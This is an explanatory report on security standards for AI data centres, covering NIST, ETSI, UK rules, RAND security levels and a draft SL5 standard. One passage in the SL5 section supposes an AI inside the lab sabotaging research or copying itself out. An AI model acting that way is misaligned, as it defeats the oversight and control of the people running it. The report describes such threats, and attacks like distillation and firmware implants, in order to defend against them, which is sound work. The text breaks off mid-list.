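# Government security standards for AI data centres and their effect on foreign customers

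## What an AI data centre holds and which government rules apply to it

An AI data centre is a facility built mainly to train AI models or run them for users, with large numbers of specialised chips. Governments care about the security of these buildings because rival states want the models inside, public bodies send sensitive data there, and businesses and public services increasingly depend on the computing. They write security standards for the facilities, decide which AI and cloud services their own agencies may use, and in some cases restrict the export of chips and models. Those rules, together with AI companies' own choices about where to run their models, determine which AI services a customer in another country can use. Accreditation is a government's formal finding that a service may handle specified public-sector work. People claim both that it shows a service is secure and that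 it keeps competitors out. To judge either claim, a reader needs to know what a data centre contains and what kind of rule is involved.

### What there is to steal, misuse or disrupt

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable, costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, and can also remove the developer's safeguards and pass an unrestricted version on to others.

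Data centres that do no training also hold model weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) explains that chips must load a model's weights into memory to answer a question. A company that opens a facility abroad only to give local users faster answers must therefore put a working copy of the model there.

It is hard to know how often attackers have stolen model weights. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but warned that data centres may not withstand the strongest attackers. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, since a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

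An outsider can get some of the value of a model's weights without access to them. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends the model a very large number of queries and trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate its answers. Because the attacker may look like any other paying user, Guo and Tomlinson want data centres to log queries and responses and search them for suspicious patterns.

The developer's algorithms, the methods and software that turn data and computing power into a good model, are also worth stealing because a rival who learns them can build new models instead of running a copy of an old one. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the Washington think tank, lists proprietary software and training data alongside chips and weights among the high-value assets in an advanced facility. It also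 raises the possibility of covert access, in which an intruder watches or manipulates the AI system without taking anything. Someone who corrupts training data or alters weights could make a model unreliable in ways that its users would struggle to detect.

Customers bring their own data. They type questions and upload files, and many connect a model to company documents or live databases that it can search before answering. Much of this data passes through shared machines. If an operator does not properly clear a chip's memory after one job, the next customer on that chip may be able to read what is left. A flaw in the software that separates customers can also let one customer reach another's data.

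The chips themselves are a target because the United States tries to keep the most advanced ones away from certain countries, particularly China. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal. A company that cannot lawfully buy the chips may still be able to rent time on them over the internet from a data centre in a third country.

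An attacker can also stop the computing service. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Gulf. *Data Center Security* (2026), a client briefing from the US law firm WilmerHale, reports that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were hit directly and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, and the water caused further damage. In September AWS said that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Customers with a second copy elsewhere were much better off, however well the site itself was secured.

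Attackers can also take a facility offline by quieter methods, such as flooding a model with requests that demand unusually heavy computation or attacking the cooling and power equipment. WilmerHale gives an example from another industry. In October 2026, attackers broke into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures, forcing the shops to throw stock away. Chips that overheat shut down or fail, so a data centre's cooling software needs protection too.

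Employees and contractors have legitimate physical access to data centres, and in many buildings other companies do too. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes the risks of colocation, in which several firms rent racks in one facility and share its power, cooling and network connections. A technician or tenant with regular access could plant a surveillance device or swap a component for an altered one. By the paper's figures, colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centres but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. The paper cites no case in which another tenant stole an AI model this way.

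### Operator, model owner and customer

Three parties have a stake in a data centre. The operator runs the facility, the model owner is the firm whose model runs there, and the customer is the person or organisation that uses the service. One firm may fill more than one role. For example, an AI company that runs its own model in its own building is both operator and model owner. When different parties fill the three roles, each has to trust the other two with something valuable, which Guo and Tomlinson call the "Trust Dilemma".

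Suppose a hospital in Portugal uses an American company's model to summarise patient records, and the model runs in a data centre that a third company operates in Spain. The hospital wants nobody else to read the records. The model owner wants to hide its weights from the operator and the hospital, and to log queries so it can detect misuse and distillation. The operator wants to know what is running on its machines, since malicious code could harm its other tenants. These aims are all reasonable, but they conflict. For example, the model owner's query log would create another copy of patient records that could leak.

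Companies have already had to choose between such interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company uses the data to study and stop attempts to get round the model's safeguards, but concedes that the policy has real drawbacks for its relations with customers.

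Technology such as confidential computing can ease some of these conflicts. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data and code from the machine's operator while they are in use, so the hospital and the model owner would not need to trust the company in Spain as much. The operator would then see less of what its tenants are doing.

Governments have interests that model owners, data centre operators and customers don't fully share. A model owner loses money if a competitor steals its weights, but a government may worry more about which country the competitor is in. An operator may be willing to rent chips to any customer who pays, even one the government distrusts. A ministry that buys an AI service is itself a customer, but it has unusually sensitive data and the power to make rules for its suppliers.

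### Four kinds of rule

Discussions of data centre security often use the word "standard" for rules with quite different legal effects. Shah and Feldman, for example, suggest that US regulators could set "baseline security standards" for data centres that house sensitive AI projects, with requirements for facility access, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware. A government could publish those requirements as advice, impose them on anyone who sells to its agencies, make them a condition of permission to export chips, or write them into a law that binds every large facility. Even if the specified safeguards, known as controls, were identical in each case, the rules would differ in who has to comply and what happens to a firm that does not.

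A voluntary technical standard sets out good practice and gains legal force only if a contract, an accreditation scheme or a statute incorporates it. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes many of the best-known ones. Its July 2026 draft on AI data centres, by Guo and Tomlinson, is voluntary for private companies. According to the draft, there is a lack of established standards and guidelines specifically for AI data centres.

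Accreditation is a decision about a particular service, made after an assessment. National schemes also call it authorisation, qualification or certification. The main civilian scheme in the United States is FedRAMP, which assesses cloud services used by federal agencies. A provider without accreditation can still sell to private customers, but it cannot take on the government work that the scheme covers. Two services in the same building can have different status, and a secure building does not by itself qualify every service that runs inside it.

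A state can license an export on conditions that bind the foreign buyer, even if the buyer has no other dealings with that state. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oversees chip exports, and its authority can extend well past delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the export rule of November 2026, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can require fresh authorisation if the operator starts to supply large amounts of their computing power to companies headquartered in China. US regulators lack jurisdiction over most of the data centres now being built overseas, as Shah and Feldman point out, so control over the chips gives Washington influence that ordinary regulation would not.

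A general legal duty applies to an operator because of what it runs, regardless of who its customers are or where its chips came from. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, would make data centres an "essential service" under existing cyber security regulations and put Ofcom, the communications regulator, in charge. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a legal briefing, the duties would start at a rated IT load of 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for a facility that a company uses solely for its own needs, and would cover foreign operators that deliver the service in the UK. Because the thresholds are based on electrical load, a large enough data centre would be covered even if it held only ordinary web servers and no AI chips.

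Ministers included data centres in the bill to match the coverage of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cyber security law for important services, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The measure was apparently not yet law in early November 2026, when techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade body, still called it a bill. Microsoft wants Parliament to narrow it, because a cloud company could otherwise be regulated twice for the same operations, as a cloud service and as a data centre.

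In the United States, some of the general duties that apply to data centres come from laws with a much wider purpose. The law firm WilmerHale advises developers to plan for review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign stakes in companies and some property deals for security risks. It also advises them to consider the Justice Department's Data Security Program, under which a contract with a supplier, employee or investor can create legal problems if it gives a country of concern access to protected data.

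### How the rules reach a customer abroad

Foreign customers may never deal with BIS or read a NIST publication. They notice the rules when a service is unavailable, is offered only in a weaker version, or has to come from a different supplier. This can happen in four ways, and the customer's own government controls only one of them.

1. The customer's own government may accept only accredited services, so that a ministry cannot buy even a very capable model from a provider that lacks the national approval.
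2. The exporting state may restrict chips, as the United States did on 19 November 2026 when, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it imposed new licence requirements, with exceptions for certain companies, on advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the UAE.
3. The exporting state may restrict a model: on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company disabled both models for every customer in order to comply, and the controls stayed in place until the end of the month, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported.
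4. The provider may decline to host a model in some places, for instance because local law could force it to disclose data or because the site lies in a region at risk of war, both of which Brookings counts among the hazards of building abroad.

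## The cyber and physical controls that official standards require

Most of the detailed safeguards behind US security rules come from one general-purpose catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, which NIST (2020) wrote for all federal information systems. Federal procurement rules and FedRAMP also require contractors to apply it, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the US law firm Wiley Rein. In 2026 NIST and the European standards body ETSI each published a document on AI computing, but both focus on the computers, and older standards still cover the buildings that house them.

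### How NIST's catalogue works

The catalogue has 20 families of controls, each with a two-letter code. Several cover the computers themselves, such as access control (AC) and system and communications protection (SC). Personnel security (PS) covers staff, supply chain risk management (SR) covers where equipment and software come from, and physical and environmental protection (PE) covers doors, guards, power, fire and temperature. NIST numbers the controls within each family in the order it added them, so PE-3 is no more important than PE-18.

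Each control opens with a statement of what the organisation must do, followed by an explanation and a list of related controls. Many also have enhancements, numbered in brackets, that make the control stricter or more specific. PE-3(3), for instance, adds round-the-clock guards to PE-3. An organisation that picks an enhancement must also adopt the control it belongs to.

No organisation has to implement the whole catalogue. NIST has drawn up general baselines for low, moderate and high levels of risk, and FedRAMP has adapted them for cloud services. An organisation starts with a baseline, then adds or adjusts controls.

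### One control, from text to evidence

PE-3, the control on physical access, requires an organisation to check that people are authorised before letting them in, and to control entrances with guards or with devices such as card readers. The organisation must also keep entry logs, escort visitors, secure its keys and count them regularly. It must change the lock if someone loses a key or leaves the job with one.

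NIST leaves blanks in this text where the organisation specifies which entrances are covered, when a visitor needs an escort and how often to count the keys. An operator can therefore comply whether it counts them every week or every three years, unless a contract or a programme such as FedRAMP fixes the interval. Assessors judge the operator against the completed text.

Physical access requirements also depend on the baseline. STIGViewer's *Physical Access Control*, an entry in a compliance tool, lists PE-3 at the low, moderate and high baselines. An enhancement, PE-3(1), adds a separate check at the rooms that hold the equipment, but STIGViewer's *System Access* lists it only at the high baseline. An operator at the moderate baseline could therefore, in principle, meet PE-3 by checking badges only at the front door.

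An AI company that rents space in someone else's building can "inherit" PE-3 from the operator, meaning that it relies on the operator's guards and locks and doesn't have to build or assess its own. This avoids a great deal of duplicated work, and NIST considers many physical controls good candidates for inheritance. But one weak door then exposes every tenant. NIST also warns that two controls with the same code may not give the same protection, because the operator may have filled in the blanks with values that don't suit the tenant's risk. A model owner should therefore want to read those values as well as the certificate that lists PE-3.

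The operator then has to produce evidence. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* requires assessors to establish whether the organisation has implemented the control correctly, whether it operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2*, a compliance guide from The Art of Service, lists their three methods as examine, interview and test. For PE-3, an assessor might compare the list of authorised staff with the door logs, ask a guard what happens when a visitor arrives without an escort, and try to get in with a cancelled card.

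These methods don't provide equally strong evidence. For PE-1, the written policy on physical security, a handbook from O'Reilly lists documents to read and staff to interview but nothing to test. That is reasonable for a policy, but an assessor who treated PE-3 the same way would learn how the operator intends to control entry and little about what happens in practice. NIST warns against this in its assessment guide, quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, saying that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

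At the end, the assessor writes a report on which controls work and which do not. The operator fixes what it can and schedules the remaining repairs in a "plan of action and milestones", so an assessed system may still have known weaknesses.

NIST updates the catalogue in small steps. Its latest listed release, from 27 August 2025, mainly concerned how organisations develop and repair software. PE-3 is not among the changes listed on the page for NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020).

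### NIST's draft on AI data centres

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later NIST published the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, and took comments on it until 25 September 2026. Guo and Tomlinson started from NIST's existing work on supercomputers, which scientists use for large simulations and which strongly influenced the design of AI data centres. NIST already has an overlay for supercomputers, which is a version of the SP 800-53 controls adapted to one kind of system, so Guo and Tomlinson looked for what is different about AI.

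They divide the computing environment into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the chips that train and run models, and the fast networks that join them.
- The data storage zone holds training data and models, and may fetch material from outside sources such as a customer's documents.
- The access zone connects the facility to the outside world. Users and administrators log in here, and an "AI gateway" receives each request and routes it to a suitable server.
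- In the management zone, administrators configure the machines, and security staff watch the logs for signs of trouble.

The access zone of an AI data centre has to do much more than a supercomputer's, because an AI service may take requests from a large and varied group of users and its storage systems constantly exchange data with outsiders. Guo and Tomlinson treat the gateway as a chokepoint that operators should monitor closely. They add that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves. Limiting the speed of outgoing data would help prevent theft of model weights, since the files are large and a slow copy gives defenders more time to notice.

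Much of the draft is a list of threats. Some arise because customers share machines, and operators may split a single chip between several customers. A malicious customer might find leftover data in a chip's memory, break out of its own virtual machine into the host computer, or infer what another customer is doing from side effects of that customer's work. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research on "Rowhammer" attacks, in which an attacker accesses some memory cells so often that nearby ones change value. Researchers have used this method on AI chips to make a model much less accurate.

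Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In December 2022 someone slipped a malicious component called torchtriton into PyTorch, a software framework widely used by AI developers. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and software. Guo and Tomlinson's concrete examples all involve software, but they also worry about hardware, because demand for AI equipment has pushed manufacturers to work quickly and parts come from all over the world.

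Insiders are a threat because they already have access. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders, along with employees, contractors and administrators, because an agent can act on its own inside the system. PE-3, which covers physical access, doesn't protect against agents because they don't physically enter the facility.

Attackers can hide especially well in firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. An intruder who takes it over can operate below the operating system, at a level many security tools can't inspect. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system and even a new disk. Some cloud companies rent out whole servers, and a customer with that much control could try to infect the firmware before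 the next customer uses the machine.

### What the draft proposes and leaves out

Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware "root of trust" to protect against firmware attacks. This is a tamper-resistant component that checks each piece of software before it runs. To protect against insiders and stolen passwords, they recommend zero trust, in which the system keeps checking every user, device and program even after letting them in. They want a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service, and training runs to recover from failures without starting again. If one machine fails partway through a step, the others can repeat only the part that was lost.

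Guo and Tomlinson mainly propose confidential computing to address the trust problem between customer, model owner and operator. It would not end the conflict over query logs, because whoever holds a log can still read what customers typed. Running the gateway inside the protected hardware might keep the log from the operator, but probably not from the model owner. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that good design can balance security, privacy and performance, but they do not settle who should hold the logs or for how long.

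They would also build in continuous checks, so that a facility could show users, operators and exporters in real time that it complies. A government that allows chips to be exported, like a distant customer, can't easily see what happens inside the building.

The recommendations in the draft by Guo and Tomlinson are much broader than PE-3, and the draft's official page lists no SP 800-53 control families. An assessor has no completed statement to check, so an operator can follow the advice but cannot yet pass an assessment against it. That may change, because SP 800-53 itself became a contract requirement. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* cites this precedent, and Wiley Rein, the law firm that published it, expects the new document to shape federal purchasing in a similar way. The firm also complains, in effect, that the draft calls security a shared responsibility but gives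 most of the work to operators. It helps companies comment on NIST drafts, so it has a commercial reason to stress the stakes.

The bigger limitation is that Guo and Tomlinson exclude the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel, which they leave to a related initiative. The document therefore doesn't cover vetting suppliers or screening staff, although they describe supply chain attacks and insiders as serious threats. These omissions matter most at the sites that train the most capable models, where the likely attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the four zones the document covers. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that these sites hold so much value in one place that their owners must expect capable state attackers and sophisticated insiders.

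NIST has at least begun to discuss the missing parts. *Securing AI Data Center*, its announcement of a workshop on 22 and 23 July 2026, lists construction, power, and physical and personnel security among the topics. The programme includes a session on facilities and a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for an AI data centre security standard. Speakers from outside government had proposals for sites that could resist a hostile state, a much more demanding aim than that of the ordinary baselines.

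Since comments closed in September, NIST has apparently published neither a final SP 800-239 nor a companion document on buildings. Its 2 November report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), instead covers how to respond when an AI system is attacked or causes harm. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's current term for AI.) According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and examine what AI companies should log. In a separate project, NIST is writing overlays that adapt SP 800-53 controls to AI systems, and it asked for early comments on an outline for predictive AI, due by 13 February 2026. The overlays could eventually give assessors something specific to check, at least for the software.

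### ETSI's requirements for AI computing platforms

ETSI produced specific requirements sooner. On 2 June 2026 it announced TS 104 033, a technical specification for the platforms that train and run AI models (ETSI, 2026). A platform here means the chips, storage, networks and software together, whether in a large data centre or in smaller equipment near the user.

Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that ETSI prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have complete control over a machine. A thief with a stolen root password therefore could not simply log in from another country. ETSI also says that users and systems should get only the access they need, and that the platform should be able to check at start-up that nobody has altered its components. Where customers share AI chips, the platform should keep their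 work separate.

Several requirements concern the model itself. The platform should protect models and data in storage, in transit and during processing. ETSI's methods include giving each customer a separate encryption key and tying decryption to particular hardware, which would make a stolen file of weights much less useful on any other machine. The platform should also detect attacks on running models, protect its logs from alteration and let training resume after a failure or a cyberattack. A "model bill of materials" records how developers built and trained the model, which could help investigators trace the source of poisoned data.

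ETSI's list overlaps heavily with the advice from Guo and Tomlinson, but it is written as requirements that a buyer could copy into a contract and ask a supplier to demonstrate one by one. Like NIST's draft, the specification is voluntary, and it does not cover fences, guards or generators.

### From the fence to the rack

An American operator still has to rely on the PE family for controls on the building itself. These controls are layered, so someone who gets past one should meet another.

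| Layer | Safeguards in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|
| Site | A location chosen with physical hazards in mind (PE-23) |
| Perimeter | Bollards, concrete slabs and vehicle barriers (PE-3(7)) |
| Entrance | Identity checks, logs and visitor escorts (PE-3); guards at all hours (PE-3(3)); double doors that stop one person slipping in behind another (PE-3(8)) |
| Corridors and cabling | Alarms and cameras (PE-6(1)); locked wiring closets and protected cables (PE-4) |
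| Equipment room | A separate access check (PE-3(1)) and separate monitoring (PE-6(4)) |
| Rack | Locked cabinets (PE-3(4)); seals or coatings that reveal tampering (PE-3(5)) |
| Way out | Authorisation and records for equipment that enters or leaves (PE-16); checks for stolen data or parts (PE-3(2)) |

The inner layers are especially important in a shared building, where another company's technician may be authorised to enter the corridor and even the equipment room. In that case, a locked cabinet and a tamper seal protect the equipment better than the fence does. Exit checks help against smuggling because a smuggler has to get the chips out of the building. An operator can also use PE-20 to track the location of valuable equipment inside the building.

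Much of this is optional. NIST sets three general baselines in SP 800-53B, the companion volume to SP 800-53. None of them, even the one for high-risk systems, includes round-the-clock guards, vehicle barriers, double doors, locked cabinets or tamper seals. Many operators use these anyway because customers and insurers expect them, but a customer told that a data centre "meets SP 800-53" at some baseline cannot assume that it has any of the five.

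The PE family also covers the equipment that keeps the computers running. PE-11 requires an uninterruptible power supply, usually batteries that last long enough to start a generator or shut the machines down safely. PE-13 requires fire detection and suppression with an independent source of energy, and PE-14 requires the operator to hold temperature and humidity at levels it has chosen. PE-10 requires an emergency switch that cuts the power to protect staff in a fire, and the operator must prevent unauthorised people from using it to take the whole site offline.

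Outside the US government, many companies rely on ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The standard includes physical controls, and private auditors certify organisations against it. NIST publishes a table that matches its own controls to the ISO ones, but cautions readers not to treat matched controls as equivalent. An American agency would therefore learn something about a data centre in Spain from its ISO certificate, but not everything the agency needs to know.

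### The UK's move from advice to legal duties

The UK has so far relied mostly on advice. Its National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which specialises in physical and personnel security, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publish joint guidance for the owners and users of data centres. The guidance covers much of what SP 800-239 leaves out, including the perimeter, the data halls, staff and suppliers. It also covers "meet-me rooms", where companies' networks connect and an intruder could reach many of them at once. The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gave operators closer official support but no new security duties.

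The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as ministers introduced it in November 2025, would require operators of data centres above its electrical thresholds to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to their systems. They would also have to notify the regulator of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. British operators do not have these duties until the bill becomes law.

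"Appropriate and proportionate" leaves even more to judgement than the blanks in PE-3. British regulators often assess such duties with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which describes the results an organisation should achieve and lets it choose how to achieve them. The framework is not specific to AI, but the NIST workshop programme lists a talk by Tom Green of the University of Bristol on adopting it for a leading AI supercomputer. An operator with an unusual building may prefer this approach, but it makes it harder for a foreign customer to compare a British site with an American one, because the British operator may have no list of controls to hand over.

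### Testing the standards against the Gulf drone strikes

Most of the physical controls in these standards were irrelevant to the Iranian drone strikes on AWS data centres in March 2026. Guards and double doors stop people, and concrete barriers stop lorries, but none of these stops an explosive delivered by air.

Some of the controls for power, fire and water do apply after an impact. Backup batteries and generators can keep undamaged machines running, and PE-9(1) adds a second power cable on a separate path in case something cuts the first. But safeguards can interfere with each other, as happened when the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. PE-15 addresses water leaks by requiring a shut-off valve that staff can reach, but closing it during a fire would also cut off the water needed to fight the fire.

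PE-23, the control on facility location, comes closest to addressing the risk of military attack. It requires an organisation to consider physical hazards when planning a site, and NIST's examples include floods, earthquakes, terrorism and vandalism. Attack by another country's armed forces is not among them, though an operator may still consider it. Because PE-23 only requires operators to consider hazards, one could record the risk of war, decide that the business justified it, build in the Gulf and still comply. PE-23 is also absent from all three of NIST's general baselines.

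Second copies, which served some AWS customers well, fall under a different control family, contingency planning (CP). The hard part is keeping the copies far enough apart. Cloud companies divide a region into zones with separate buildings and power, so that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. But the drones hit two UAE sites on the same day. Distances that protect against a fire may be far too short in a military campaign, and a customer who wanted real safety needed a copy in another country.

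A ministry or bank whose national law requires its data to stay in the country may have to accept that all its copies are within range of the same attacker. A model's owner can restore an AI service by loading the weights in a data centre elsewhere, if enough chips are free there, but every additional site that holds the weights is another place from which someone could steal them. Keeping the model in only one or two very secure buildings reduces that risk but makes the service easier to disable.

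Air defence is the job of the state where a data centre stands, and no data centre standard can provide it. The operator can harden the site to some extent and keep spare capacity abroad, and the customer can pay for backup copies and practise switching to them. In a region at risk of war, these arrangements deserve at least as much of the customer's attention as physical access controls.

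## What it would take to keep model weights from a hostile state

NIST's general baselines depend on how much harm a breach would do, whoever the attacker is. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, started from the attacker instead. It sorted hacking operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, then listed the protection that a model's weights would need against each class. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same classes, with these figures:

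| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine work | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
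| SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

Each security level (SL) includes everything below it. From SL2 up, a company keeps weights only on servers. SL3 adds protection against the company's own employees. SL4 adds a long list of requirements, including hardware that limits how fast data can leave and controls equivalent to FedRAMP's High baseline. At SL5, a company maintains eight layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other seven fail.

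These lists are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about how to stop the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 it thought SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies.

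### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out specific controls for the top level, SL5. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that aims to make AI companies able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, so operators that already use those controls can see what they would have to add. No law requires operators to follow it. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard but do not necessarily endorse it.

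The draft covers only measures a company must start years in advance, such as those involving buildings and chip design. It focuses mainly on an AI company that has almost automated its own research, because a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage its AI. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the most capable models, the research behind them, and the data that goes in and out. They also treat the AI as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out, but this version includes no measures specifically for that threat.

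The "SL5 Network" has no connection to any outside network. It can join several sites, including offices, over encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

Inside the SL5 Network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the weights and the machines that use them directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Most research happens in the rest of the network, where AI models can run experiments in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

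### How long a thief would need

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the capacity of the link. If a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, copying them takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about three months at 1 megabit per second. RAND suggests 400 kilobytes an hour for one type of interface that researchers might use, and at that rate stealing the weights would take 285 years.

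A thief may not need a full-size copy, however. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a model can still perform well with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. RAND advises operators to assume that a useful copy could be at least ten times smaller than the original.

| What the thief takes | 10 gigabits per second | 1 megabit per second | 400 kilobytes per hour |
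|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days | 285 years |
| 4-bit copy, 250 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 23 days | 71 years |
| A tenth of the file, 100 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 9 days | 29 years |

The limit works best in hardware, such as a slow cable, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the limit restricts theft even if nobody notices the attack. They set no figure, since the right one depends on the model's size, and they concede that the method fails if models become small or if the enclave has to send out large amounts of data.

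RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. For a completely isolated SL5 network, RAND would allow up to 50 gigabytes to leave each month across all routes. A 100-gigabyte copy of the weights could get out in two months at that rate, so the cap alone would not be enough. RAND would also require several people to approve every removal and each storage device to hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights.

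A bandwidth cap does little to protect algorithms, because an important training method may fit on a page and an employee can give it away in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Protecting algorithms means restricting what people know and whom they talk to, which would affect daily work much more than a bandwidth cap does.

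### Buildings, chips and people

The draft's building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, which sets standards for rooms where US agencies handle especially sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues apply some of these rules to a "Red Zone", which must contain every machine that can reach the protected models. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Every entrance has double doors, which none of NIST's general baselines includes. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and the equipment has no cameras or microphones.

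Computers also give off faint electromagnetic signals that can reveal what they are processing. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding, as well as power equipment that stops anyone reading information from the electricity supply. Racks that process the most sensitive models need a second shield that reduces signal power by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion.

The chips must protect the weights even from the server they are installed in. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt traffic to other chips and run only signed code. They also want the chips physically protected against tampering, because a chip has to decrypt data to compute with it.

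Current confidential computing falls short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. The Portuguese hospital in the earlier example could use confidential computing to keep the Spanish operator's administrators from reading its records remotely, but it would still have to trust the technicians who can open the machines.

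An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues suggest either firmware that checks the order of operations or chips that run only bundles of operations verified in advance. It is unclear whether either would work for everything a company needs to do with a model. Security features in the chip itself take years to develop, so companies have to ask manufacturers for them while the chips are still being designed.

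The draft assigns staff to five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and their referees. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them at SenL-5. These employees also accept restrictions on what they do after they leave the company.

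### What existing baselines miss

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO 27001, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that many of the controls are still essential, but concluded that the standards were designed for a different kind of facility.

Ordinary network security concentrates on traffic that enters or leaves a building, but in a training cluster, enormous amounts of data pass between the chips. The points where a security tool would normally inspect traffic may not exist there, and even where inspection is possible, it may be too slow. A security team that suspects an intrusion must also weigh the risk of leaving the cluster running against the valuable computing time lost by shutting it down.

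Checkpoints, the saved progress from which a training run can resume, are another weak point. Each one is a portable copy of the model, so a backup system that looks routine may hold some of the company's most valuable property. The foundation wants operators to protect checkpoint storage as well as they protect other highly privileged systems. It also wants stronger protection for the management network, since an intruder there could spread across a whole cluster.

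The foundation recommends starting with NIST's high baseline and adding an overlay for AI training, as Thiergart and colleagues did in their draft. This would let companies keep existing controls and assessment methods. The strength of the additions would still have to be decided, since an overlay could be designed to stop criminals or the most capable states.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) based partly on input from 21 experts, focuses more on hardware. Attackers could work out an encryption key by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Independent researchers struggle to test for this because manufacturers keep their designs private. Attackers could also tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it reaches the site, and responsibility for detecting the tampering is spread across several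 suppliers.

IAPS makes four recommendations to Western governments:

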